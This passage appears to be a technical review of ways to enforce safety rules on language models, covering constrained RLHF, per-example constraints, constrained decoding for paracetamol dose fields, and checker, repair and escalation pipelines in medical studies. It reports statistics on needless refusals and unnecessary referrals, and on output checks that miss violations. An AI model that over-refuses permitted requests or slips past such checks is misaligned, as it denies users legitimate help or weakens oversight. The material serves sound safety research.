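For language models, the starting point is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's comparisons of answers. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare answers separately for helpfulness and for harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm comparisons. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. A multiplier rises when the average cost is too high.

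The researchers compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than the multiplier. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also added new human comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

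Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a harm score of zero or less. They replaced this with a limit on the average score because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer. Averaging lets very safe answers make up for harmful ones. For example, if one answer scores +3 and three others score −2 each, the average is −0.75, which meets a limit of zero.

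Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method counts every negative cost as zero, so the same four answers would average +0.75 and exceed the limit. In their comparison, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of Safe RLHF training, but only a few were unsafe with their method. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 also prevents this offsetting.

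*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) drops the adjustable weight and returns to a fixed penalty. Other researchers have kept the multiplier and adapted it to GRPO, where the usual division by the group's standard deviation again causes problems. Han (2026) shows in *Safety as a Budget* that this division can cancel the multiplier completely. In Han's runs, the multiplier rose above 3 without reducing harmful answers. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid the problem by standardising the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers.

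### How checker errors move the limit

The multiplier responds to the measured rate, so the checker's errors change the limit that training actually enforces. With $m$ for the share of violations missed and $a$ for the share of compliant answers flagged, the measured rate equals the limit when the true rate is

$$v = \frac{\varepsilon - a}{1 - m - a}$$

If a checker misses half of all violations and raises no false alarms, a stated limit of 1% allows a true rate of 2%. No model could meet a 1% limit with the checker in the earlier example, which missed 10% of violations and flagged 5% of compliant answers. Even a model that never broke the rule would have a measured rate of 5%, so the weight would keep rising.

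Han observed this in an experiment with a small model that answers questions about images. Training used a 10% limit on harmful help and a 10% limit on needless refusals, each with its own multiplier. The scorer reported an average refusal rate of 18% on harmless requests when the true rate was 2%. The program therefore raised the penalty for refusing, which worked against the limit on harm. On new adversarial prompts, the harmful share was 7.6%, only slightly below the 8.9% from training without limits.

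Han then used a few hundred labelled answers to correct the scores that the multipliers relied on, and the harmful share fell to 4.8%. Needless refusals rose from 2.7% to 4.0% on 100 harmless requests chosen because they look risky. A limit on refusals allows such an increase as long as the rate stays below the limit.

### Needless referrals in a clinical test

In medicine, the counterpart of a needless refusal is often an unnecessary referral. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 2,428 records of visits to general practitioners. The model questions a simulated patient, can examine them and order tests, and then either treats them or refers them to a specialist. Chen and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and another with the constrained version, then tested both versions on 201 patients who needed a referral and 284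 who did not.

| Training | Required referrals missed | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with multipliers | 82.1% | 26.1% |

The multipliers did slightly better than ordinary GRPO on both measures, but the difference in missed referrals was only about three patients. The model still failed to refer more than four in five of the patients who needed a referral, and unnecessary referrals rose by five percentage points. Chen and colleagues had capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. Once a multiplier reaches its cap, it acts as a fixed penalty, and the stated limit no longer determines the result.

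Missed referrals alone would be a misleading measure. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model that Chen and colleagues tested without further training, missed only 40.3% of required referrals but also referred 71.8% of the patients a general practitioner could have treated.

### How an average hides a dangerous group

Suppose that a service receives 1,000 questions about medicines. For 990 of them, the chance that the answer breaks a dose rule is 0.1%. The other 10 are about children with kidney disease, and for these the chance is 40%. The average is

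$$\frac{990 \times 0.001 + 10 \times 0.4}{1{,}000} \approx 0.5\%$$

Five expected violations in 1,000 answers is within a limit of 1%, so the multiplier falls and training penalizes violations less. Yet about four of the five concern the ten children. Tightening the limit to 0.4% might not help them, because the model could meet it by eliminating every violation in the other 990 answers.

A developer who suspects the problem can give children with kidney disease their own limit and multiplier. That works only if the developer has thought of the group and has enough questions about it to measure a rate. A per-case constraint doesn't require naming the group, because it applies to each input separately:

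$$P(V \mid x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every question } x$$

With a limit of 1%, the model now fails on all ten questions about the children. A model that met this limit could still recommend an overdose in one of every hundred answers to the same question, so a per-case constraint does not make violations impossible.

### One multiplier for each training example

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a way to train language models with per-case constraints. The method uses ordinary fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so it needs a rule loss that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. The probability of a forbidden answer meets this requirement, unlike a checker's yes-or-no verdict on a finished answer.

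Let $\ell_i$ be the rule loss for training example $i$, and let $g_i = \ell_i - \varepsilon$ be the amount by which it exceeds the limit. Each example has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$, which rises while $g_i$ is positive and falls towards zero while $g_i$ is negative. If the rule loss is the probability of a violation, each question about the children exceeds a limit of 0.01 by 0.39. With a step size of 1, its multiplier goes from 0 to 0.39 after one update and keeps growing until the model meets the limit on that question. The multipliers for the other 990 questions stay at zero, so training doesn't make the model more cautious where it is already safe.

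Hounie and colleagues then replace the ordinary Lagrangian with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term. The contribution of example $i$ to the training loss becomes

$$\alpha\left(g_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha}\right)_+^2 - \frac{\lambda_i^2}{4\alpha}$$

The plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. When the bracket is positive, the expression simplifies to $\lambda_i g_i + \alpha g_i^2$. The first part is the usual Lagrangian penalty, and the second grows with the square of the excess. The effective weight on the rule loss is therefore $\lambda_i + 2\alpha g_i$. With $\alpha = 1$, a multiplier of 0.39 and an excess of 0.39, the weight is 1.17. If the excess falls to 0.05, the weight falls to 0.49 before the multiplier changes.

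This extra term can also create a minimum at the limit where a fixed weight does not, as in the example with $\cos x$. Ramirez and colleagues note that the damping they used there is equivalent to an augmented Lagrangian.

For each training batch, the program computes each example's ordinary loss and rule loss, updates the examples' multipliers, and then adjusts the model's parameters by one step. It has to store only one extra number per example, and Hounie and colleagues found no noticeable increase in training time.

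Some limits may be impossible to meet, perhaps because an example has the wrong label or conflicts with another one. Its multiplier would then grow indefinitely and distort the rest of training. To prevent this, Hounie and colleagues allow each limit to loosen by an amount $u_i$, at a cost of $\beta u_i^2$:

$$\ell_i \le \varepsilon + u_i$$

A large $\beta$ penalizes loosening heavily, which keeps the limits strict. A formula gives the best value of each $u_i$ from the current excess and multiplier, so the program doesn't have to search for it separately. As a result, the multiplier shrinks slightly at each update and can't grow without limit.

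This relaxation calls for caution with dose limits because it loosens the limits that are hardest to meet, which may well be those for the children with kidney disease. A developer could instead ask a pharmacist to examine the cases with the largest values of $u_i$.

### The refusal experiment

Hounie and colleagues tested the method on refusals with Llama-7B, an older open-weight model. For each of about 12,600 unsafe requests on violence, financial crime and privacy violations, the probability of a standard refusal had to be above a threshold. For each harmless request, it had to be below another threshold. Within these limits, the model had to stay as close as possible to a helpful version of itself from before the safety training.

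They then measured how often the trained model refused 600 unsafe requests held out of training. To measure helpfulness, they had GPT-5.1 judge the trained model's answers to harmless instructions against the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no loss of quality.

| Method | Unsafe requests refused | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Average constraint, loosest | 39.7% | 49.6% |
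| Average constraint, strictest | 100.0% | 41.2% |
| Per-case constraints | 99.8% | 45.0% |
| Per-case, relaxed ($\beta = 20$) | 73.0% | 46.8% |
| Per-case, relaxed ($\beta = 5$) | 21.0% | 49.9% |

At almost the same refusal rate, per-case constraints lowered the win rate by five points, while the average constraint lowered it by nearly nine. Relaxation recovered most of the lost helpfulness, but at $\beta = 5$ the model answered about four in five unsafe requests.

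The limit on needless refusals applies only to the probability of one standard refusal text, whose average log probability per token can be at most −2. For a refusal of ten tokens, that is a probability of at most about two in a billion. The model could still refuse in other words, and Hounie and colleagues don't report how often it turned down harmless requests. Needless refusals would show up only indirectly, in the win rate. The test for refusing unsafe requests was crude, because it counted any answer that began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal.

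In the 5% of test cases with the highest rule losses, the average loss was 0.09 with per-case constraints, 0.31 with an average constraint and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. A stricter average constraint may not be enough to fix these worst cases. When Hounie and colleagues tightened it in a second experiment, on ranking search results, the typical case improved, but losses in the worst 5% stayed above 110. Raising the fixed penalty a hundredfold reduced those losses from 224 to 21, while per-case constraints reduced them to 1.5 or less.

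All these experiments used small models (at most about 7 billion parameters), and none used a medical or financial rule. Applying the method to a dose limit would require a smooth rule loss for every wording of an overdose. Semantic loss has the same difficulty with long answers.

### What the mathematics promises

In a convex problem, where every local minimum is the best solution overall, the right multiplier leads to the best model that meets the limit. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains that developers therefore alternate between approximate updates of the model and the multipliers. The best multiplier for the Lagrangian may then lead to a model that breaks the limit or is needlessly cautious.

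The augmented Lagrangian narrows this gap. Hounie and colleagues prove that, for the relaxed problem on the training data, the best value that adjusting the multipliers can reach equals the best value of the constrained problem. The proof needs only mild conditions, such as a bounded range for the parameters and losses that vary continuously with them. But it also assumes that training finds the best possible model for each set of multipliers. In practice, training takes one small step per batch, and nobody can confirm that it has found that model. The relaxed problem also always has a solution, because every limit can loosen as far as necessary. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a trained model meets the original limits, even on its training examples.

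The mathematical guarantees are even weaker for new questions. Each multiplier belongs to a training example, so a new patient's case has none. Hounie and colleagues give no bound on how far results on unseen cases can differ from results in training. In an early run with a different safety dataset, per-case constraints clearly changed the model's behaviour on the training examples but left it almost unchanged on the test examples. For the main experiment they switched to examples from a larger collection and kept only those on which all the human labellers had agreed, so the good results depend partly on the choice of data. In Han's results, a 5% limit on harmful help in training gave a rate of 6.5% on new adversarial prompts, although limits of 10% and 20% were met.

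*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes a related criticism, that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. The paper instead uses a framework with probabilistic guarantees, which requires statistical evidence about the trained model.

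## Controlling the answer while it is being written

None of the training methods can guarantee that the next answer will obey a rule, so a developer who runs the model may also want to intervene while it writes. The weakest intervention is to state the rule in the prompt, and the strongest is to have other software write the regulated words.

### Rules in the prompt

A sentence such as "Never recommend more than 4,000 mg of paracetamol in 24 hours" takes effect as soon as a developer adds it to the prompt, and anyone can edit it when the rule changes. The instruction makes compliant answers more likely, but the model can still generate any forbidden token.

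*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) puts more than 80 financial rules into the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 as "soft constraints", with an instruction to verify its calculations against them. Akinfaderin and Subramanian used Amazon's formalisation tool to turn accounting standards, SEC requirements and arithmetic checks into SMT formulas, each with an English version. One rule, for example, defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. No solver checks the model's answer.

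A judge model then marked answers to questions about the filings of four companies.

| System | Factually correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model with retrieved passages | 52.4% |
| With calculator, Python and web search added | 90.4% |
| With the rules added as well | 94.7% |

The rules added 4.3 percentage points and the tools added 38. Akinfaderin and Subramanian's hit rates for finding the right passages are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests a test of about 21 questions. If so, the rules corrected about one answer, and the 4.3-point gain may not be reliable. The test also measured whether statements about company accounts were true, so it doesn't show how often financial advice broke the rules.

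### Blocking tokens

Constrained decoding removes forbidden tokens before the sampling procedure can pick them. Suppose a clinic's app has the model fill in a dosing field of the form "[strength] mg every [whole number] hours". The patient is an adult with a limit of 4,000 mg who takes no other paracetamol, and the model has written "1,000 mg every". The program then does four things:

1. It tracks the text so far. Here it needs to remember only that the strength is 1,000 mg and that the interval comes next.
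2. It finds the tokens that still allow a valid ending. Since 1,000 × 24/h is at most 4,000 only when h is at least 6, the interval must be six hours or longer.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and sampling continues as usual.

If $A_t$ is the set of tokens allowed at step $t$, the new probability of an allowed token is

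$$P_C(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\alpha_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \sum_{a \in A_t} P(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the earlier example, the model gave "6 hours" a probability of 0.90, "4 hours" 0.07 and "8 hours" 0.03. Blocking "4 hours" leaves $\alpha_t = 0.93$, so the other two rise to 0.968 and 0.032.

The second step is harder than it looks, because a token may be only part of a number. If the model writes digits one at a time, a "1" after "every" could become "1 hour", which breaks the limit, or "12 hours", which doesn't. The program has to allow the "1" and then require a second digit. In *ChopChop*, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in which the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", their program blocks "+", because that would make the even number 2 part of the sum. It allows another "2", because the model can still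 finish with 1+221.

Sometimes the program has to look further ahead. If the patient can take only 500 mg more that day, no interval in the field makes 1,000 mg acceptable, so the program must block "1,000" before the model writes the interval. If the patient has already reached the limit, the field needs another valid entry, such as "no more paracetamol today", because otherwise the model has no valid way to finish.

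For a short field like this, the program can use a finite automaton, a list of states and the permitted moves between them. Each state records the earlier choices that limit the rest of the field, such as the strength already written.

This procedure requires the model to write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, so one position might receive "1,000 mg" and another "4 hours". Each is acceptable in some valid answer, but together they make 6,000 mg a day. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) solved this by using the automaton to sample all the positions jointly. On a test of function calls, where a model must write a correctly structured request to other software, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.5%, with less than 5% extra running time.

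### Soundness and completeness

A constrained decoder is sound if every answer it returns satisfies the constraint. It is complete if it can still return every answer that satisfies the constraint. In the dosing field, a decoder that always blocks the digit "1" after "every" cannot return the valid answer "12 hours", so it is incomplete. One that blocks only "4 hours" and "5 hours" is unsound, because it allows "3 hours". A developer can prove that a constrained decoder is sound for every answer, whereas the soundness of Amazon's checker was a percentage measured on a test.

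Nagy and colleagues show that soundness is easier to achieve than completeness. Checking the finished text against the constraint before returning it makes the whole procedure sound, even if the step-by-step check sometimes accepts a partial text that has no valid completion. Completeness can be impossible to achieve. For the rules on data types in the programming language TypeScript, no check on partial programs can be both sound and complete.

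With a sound decoder, the chance of a violation in the dosing field is zero for every patient, which is stricter than any average or per-case limit used in training. As with any checker, this guarantee covers only the rule as coded and the facts supplied. The decoder may also run out of time before it finds an answer.

### An exact cap on drug interactions

Some rules apply to a combination of choices. Whether a drug is acceptable may depend on the other drugs on a patient's list, so a program that builds or repairs the list one drug at a time can make an early choice that rules out good choices later.

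Suppose a patient needs two drugs that don't interact. Drug A has a score of 0.9, B and C have 0.8 each, and D has 0.1. A interacts with both B and C. A simple repair program starts with the two highest scores, A and B, finds the interaction and removes B. It can't add C either, so it adds D, for a total score of 1.0. The best permitted pair is B and C, with a total of 1.6.

Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Scores to Safe Sets*, compared the two approaches using hospital records from about 14,000 visits. The scores for 151 drugs came from the classifier in Fan, Gao and colleagues' medication system, which the researchers left unchanged. A reference table flagged 1,425 pairs of drugs as interacting. For each patient, the program solved

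$$\max_x \sum_i s_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = K, \qquad \sum_{(i,j) \in E} x_i x_j \le B$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of drug $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the drug is on the list and 0 otherwise. $K$ is the required number of drugs, $E$ is the set of flagged pairs and $B$ is the largest number of flagged pairs allowed. An optimisation solver found the best list for each patient and proved that no permitted list scored higher.

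The researchers set three caps on the share of a patient's drug pairs that could be flagged. They measured accuracy by overlap with the drugs doctors had prescribed, calculated as the number of drugs on both lists divided by the number on either.

| Cap on flagged pairs | Average share flagged, exact method | Overlap, exact method | Overlap, best repair method | Overlap, simplest repair method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
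| 13.6% | 11.8% | 0.421 | 0.419 | 0.411 |
| 10.0% | 9.3% | 0.411 | 0.406 | 0.392 |
| 8.0% | 7.5% | 0.403 | 0.396 | 0.379 |

Tightening the cap from 13.6% to 8% reduced the exact method's overlap by 0.018. Its lead over the best repair method grew as the cap tightened but stayed small, at 0.006 under the strictest cap. The larger gain is in certainty, because the cap applies directly to each patient's final list, while a training penalty does not.

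Even a cap of 8% allows up to 28 flagged interactions in a list of 27 drugs, about the average length, because 27 drugs form 351 pairs. The table of pairs also leaves out severity, dose, timing, allergies and kidney or liver function, and Agarwal and colleagues say their results do not establish clinical safety. Matching past prescriptions doesn't show that a patient would do well, either.

The method constrains a list of drugs, not free prose. If a language model then turned the list into a letter to the patient, it could leave out a drug, add one or give the wrong dose, and the solver's proof would not cover the letter.

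### Leaving the regulated words to ordinary software

For some rules, a developer can get a stronger result with much simpler tools by having a program write the part of the answer that the rule governs and letting the model write only the rest.

Controlling the answer while it is being written works best for required statements. To comply with AB 3030, a clinic can use a letter template that prints the AI disclaimer and the instructions for reaching a human at the top of the page, above the model's text. The program can check the clinic's records and omit the disclaimer if a licensed provider has reviewed the message. Every other letter sent through the template carries the disclaimer, whatever the model writes.

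Numeric limits work in a similar way. If $d$ is the size of one dose, $L$ is the patient's daily limit and $D_{\text{other}}$ is the paracetamol they already take from other products, the shortest interval in hours that keeps to the limit is

$$h = \frac{24\,d}{L - D_{\text{other}}}$$

If each dose is 1,000 mg, the daily limit is 4,000 mg and a cold remedy already supplies 2,000 mg a day, the result is 12 hours between doses. A real calculator would also apply the label's minimum gap between doses and recommend no further doses once the daily limit is reached. For an ISA, the program only has to subtract the saver's payments from the allowance.

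The developer also has to decide how the number gets into the answer. If the developer relies on the model to call the calculator and retype the result, the model may skip the call or copy the number wrongly. It is safer to have the model write a placeholder, which the program replaces with a complete, approved sentence about the dose. If the placeholder is missing, the program can stop the answer. The large gain from tools in Akinfaderin and Subramanian's test supports giving arithmetic to software, although part of that gain came from web search and several rounds of work.

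The calculator needs correct inputs. Asking the patient to select their other medicines on a form is more reliable than having a model extract them from a chat, though the patient may still forget one. A mistake in the template or the code will appear in every answer until someone corrects it.

Inserting sentences into an answer does little to enforce rules that forbid statements or set standards. For example, an added sentence cannot make a one-sided account of a bond fund "fair and balanced".

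### What the model can still write elsewhere

Even when the dosing field is correct, the text after it can contradict it. The field may read "1,000 mg every 6 hours" while the model adds, "If the pain comes back sooner, you can take the next dose after four." The model can also open a letter with the required disclaimer and then tell the patient that a doctor wrote every word. The developer can drop the free text, keep it short or forbid digits in it, although the model can still write "four" instead of "4". Catching such contradictions requires checking the complete text.

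Developers sometimes try to control free text by blocking a list of words. *Continually Self-Improving Language Models for Bariatric Surgery Question-Answering* (Atri, Shin and Hartvigsen, 2025) describes a system for patients having weight-loss surgery that blocks words and phrases considered speculative or unsafe. The paper's formula checks each token separately, so, taken literally, it would miss a banned phrase spread over several tokens.

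Blocking speculative words can also make an answer less accurate. If the list included "may" and "might", a model that would have written "this supplement might help" could instead write "this supplement helps", which is more likely to mislead. A surgeon gave the system's answers an average of 4.51 out of 5, and gave the same model 4.02 when it used retrieved text alone. But the full system also searched for new evidence and updated the model, so the scores don't measure the word list's separate effect.

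A model can often express the same meaning when specific words are banned. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked four small models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Impressive" and "Disappointing". The models still expressed the right judgement in 76.0% to 85.8% of cases, compared with 81.6% to 94.6% without the ban. Nguyen and colleagues consider this promising for content filtering, since a model can still answer without the prohibited words. The same flexibility is a problem for enforcing FINRA's ban on projecting performance, because a model that can't write "guaranteed" can call a return "dependable".

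### How blocking changes the choice between valid answers

Step-by-step blocking can change which answer the model gives, even when every answer that blocking allows complies. Suppose the model writes a strength of 1,000 mg with probability 0.8 and 500 mg with probability 0.2. After either strength, it writes "every 4 hours" with probability 0.9 and "every 6 hours" with probability 0.1. Only 1,000 mg every 4 hours exceeds the limit.

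| Answer | Original probability | Probability among valid answers | Probability with step-by-step blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg every 4 hours | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 mg every 6 hours | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 500 mg every 4 hours | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 500 mg every 6 hours | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Of the valid answers, the original model prefers 500 mg every four hours. With blocking, it usually picks 1,000 mg first, since that strength has a valid ending, and the program then forces it into an interval that it considered unlikely. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general formula for two valid answers $y$ and $y'$:

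$$\frac{P_C(y)}{P_C(y')} = \frac{P(y)}{P(y')} \times \frac{\prod_t \alpha'_t}{\prod_t \alpha_t}$$

The product for each answer is found by multiplying together the share of probability left unblocked at each step. For 1,000 mg every six hours, the product is 0.1, because the program blocked 90% of the probability at the interval. For 500 mg every four hours, it is 1, because the program blocked nothing. The odds therefore shift by a factor of ten towards 1,000 mg every six hours, the answer that needed more correction.

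Generating complete answers and discarding the invalid ones would give the undistorted probabilities in the middle column. In this example, the program would discard 72% of its answers. When valid answers are rare, the method becomes too slow to use.

### Effects on answer quality

Studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) found large losses in accuracy when a model had to answer in a strict format from its first token. Asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only an answer field, a model gave 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. The model answered correctly when it first wrote an unrestricted draft and the program applied the format only to a second version. On school mathematics problems, this change raised a 1-billion-parameter model's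 accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it by blocking lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Letting the model reason freely before it formatted the answer recovered most of the loss. Three recent commercial models lost nothing on average when the prompt only asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost an average of 15.9 points with blocking, mainly in formats other than JSON, a common format for structured data.

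Nguyen and colleagues prove that blocking can't lower the probability of the correct answer, provided that the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning stay the same and the constraint permits that answer. The formula for $P_C$ divides each allowed token's probability by a number no greater than 1, so that probability can only rise or stay the same. In the dosing table, no valid answer became less probable. However, the probability of wrong but valid answers can also rise, and by more than that of the correct answer.

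The experiments fit the proof. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint required the answer to have exactly four letters. One model correctly listed o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". With the constraint, it answered "oyaa". The gains reached 17.4 percentage points.

The findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Blocking does little harm when it applies to a final field after the model has worked out the answer, but much more when it leaves the model no room to reason. The model should therefore reason about the case first, in text that the patient doesn't see, and then fill in the dosing field under the constraint.

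The proof also depends on the constraint allowing the correct answer. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a TypeScript decoder that rejected some valid programs, including any that used a function before defining it. One model tried to call "isPalindrome", a function it had not yet defined. The decoder blocked the name after "is", so the model wrote "isNaN", an existing function that does something else. The program followed the type rules but gave wrong results. With Qwen-2.5-32B, the best model in this comparison, 72.3% of programs passed all their tests with the decoder and 82.3% without it.

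A small gap in completeness can do more damage than that. In tests with TOML, a format for settings files, a complete decoder raised exact matches from 31.3% to 48.1% for a small model and made no difference to a much larger one, which rarely made syntax errors. When Biagiola and colleagues forbade the optional space before each equals sign, the larger model's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. A dosing field that accepts "every 6 hours" but rejects "four times a day" could cause a similar problem if the model is much more likely to write the second wording. None of these studies tested medical or financial rules, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

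Training can reduce the conflict. Biagiola and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen-2.5-32B for programs that the incomplete decoder would accept, and the model's score with the decoder rose from 72.3% to 77.6%. Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each step as $\ln(1/\alpha_t)$, which equals the semantic loss for that token, so a penalty that moves probability onto permitted tokens leaves the blocker less to correct.

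## Checking, repairing and escalating finished answers

After the model finishes writing, a checker can test the whole answer, including any text around the dosing field. If the answer fails, the program can send it back to the model for repair. If the repair fails too, the program can block the answer or escalate it, which means withholding it and passing the case to a qualified person.

Suppose a user with back pain takes no other medicines, and the model drafts "two 500 mg tablets every four hours". The checker computes 6,000 mg a day. The program returns the draft to the model with that total, the 4,000 mg limit and an instruction to change the dose or the interval. The model changes "four" to "six", the checker runs again, and the user receives the answer. If the model writes "whenever it hurts" instead, the checker can't compute a daily total because the draft gives no interval. After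 a set number of failed attempts, the program shows the user a fixed message and puts the question in a pharmacist's queue.

### What repair adds to escalation

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 drafts break a rule, the checker catches 180 of them, and repair fixes 144 of those. With escalation, the program withholds the 36 answers that the model couldn't fix, and only the 20 violations that the checker missed reach users. Without escalation, 56 reach users. With $m$ again for the share of violations missed, $v$ for the share of drafts that break the rule and $r$ for the share of caught violations that repair fixes, the two rates are

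$$v_{\text{with}} = vm, \qquad v_{\text{without}} = v\bigl(m + (1-m)(1-r)\bigr)$$

The first formula doesn't contain $r$, so better repair doesn't change how many violations reach users when staff are available, though it does shorten the staff's queue. The number depends heavily on repair when nobody is available.

Each repair gives the checker another chance to miss a violation. These formulas don't include that risk because they assume that every repaired answer that passes the checker complies. If a model breaks the rule every time and the checker misses 10% of violations at random, there is a 27% chance that the draft or one of two repairs will pass.

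### The Duke study

The most detailed medical test of this sequence comes from Duke University. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, had each model write a "safety card" alongside its answer. The card is a short structured record of the type of advice, the model's confidence, any missing facts, the patient identifier it used to look up records, and a few other details. Five gates then tested the answer and the card against 15 rules, using ordinary code with no trained components:

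1. The schema gate checks that the card has the right format and all seven fields.
2. The authority gate checks that the model stays within its role. For example, a message to a patient may not contain a diagnosis, and an answer labelled as general education may not contain a specific dose.
3. The completeness gate checks how the model handles missing, outdated or contradictory facts. The model may not recommend a treatment if its own card lists missing information.
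4. The tool gate checks that the model looked up the right patient, and that it has evidence from at least one lookup before it recommends a treatment or gives a diagnosis.
5. The metamorphic gate compares answers to two versions of the same case. If the advice becomes more specific after someone removes information from the case, the answer fails.

For most failures, the program sends the model the instructions for each broken rule, allows two attempts at repair and escalates if both fail. A lookup for the wrong patient leads to an immediate block instead. None of the 15 rules compares a dose with a maximum, so the study tests the sequence but not the enforcement of dose limits.

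Wu and colleagues ran five models on two sets of 200 scenarios, one synthetic and one adapted from hospital records, under two protocols. With escalation, the program replaced each withheld answer with a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider". Without escalation, the user received the answer anyway. No clinician answered the escalated cases, so the escalation protocol measures the effect of removing an answer, not the quality of the care that follows.

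The paper reports that, with escalation, a violation reached the user in at most 6% of cases for every model, and the highest rate in its tables is 4.0%. Without escalation, the rates ranged from 0% to 50% with each model in its best setup. The table gives the results for the synthetic scenarios with up to two ordinary repairs.

| Model | Violations with no checks | Reaching users with escalation | Answers withheld | Reaching users without escalation | Successful repairs |
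|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 3.0% | 78.5% | 79.5% | 5 of 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 34.5% | 34.5% | 21 of 22 |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 13.0% | 21 of 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 21 of 22 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 21 of 24 |

With escalation, the five models look almost equally safe, but Qwen reached 3.0% by withholding nearly 80% of its answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 0.5%. All five models are well behind the current frontier, so these rates are weak evidence about today's best systems.

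The team then tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 2,935 scenarios based on 645 patient encounters at three hospitals. Without checks, 24.9% of its answers broke a rule. Repair alone reduced the rate to 2.4%. Repair and escalation together reduced it to 0.0%, and the program delivered 98.0% of the answers. The 8-billion-parameter version also reached 0.0% with escalation, but the program delivered only about 36% of its answers.

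Repair accounts for only part of the fall from 24.9% to 2.4%. The researchers also tested a setup that detects violations but never repairs them. Without escalation, that setup delivers the original answers, so its rate should match the unchecked model's 24.9%, but it was 8.7%. Something other than repair must have differed between the runs, so the fall from 8.7% to 2.4% is a better estimate of the effect of repair.

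### Why some models could not repair their answers

Wu and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the kind of mistake. Qwen often wrote a card that the program couldn't parse, and the repair step needs a valid card. A model that writes a valid card but breaks a rule about its role or its evidence can respond to a specific instruction.

This explains only some of the results. On the scenarios from hospital records, Qwen's most common failures concerned its role rather than the format, yet only 9.4% of its repairs succeeded. Meditron had no format failures in either set, partly because a separate program wrote its cards, but only 44% of its repairs succeeded in one set and 18% in the other. Some models seem to follow corrections poorly even when they can read them.

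Nearly all of Llama 8B's repairs worked, but the program still withheld about a third of its answers, probably because of the wrong-patient rule, the only rule that blocks an answer without trying to repair it. So the repair success rate, which the researchers treat as the main predictor of safety without escalation, can mislead when many violations never reach the repair step.

Blocking the answer can also come too late, because the model may already have opened or changed another patient's record by the time the gate finds the wrong identifier. In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) point out that in some regulated industries a violation counts as a regulatory finding even if a monitor catches it. They recommend that software decide which steps the model may take at each point, with checks on the output as a second layer.

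Additional prompts that guided the model back to the required format raised the share of Qwen's answers that the program delivered from 21.5% to 51.5% and cut its rate without escalation from 79.5% to 49.5%. The researchers recommend these prompts for general use, but Qwen was the only model that clearly benefited. Meditron's rate without escalation rose from 13.0% to 20.5% on the same scenarios, and Llama 70B's rose from 2.4% to 4.1% on the hospital scenarios.

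### More specific feedback, or a solver

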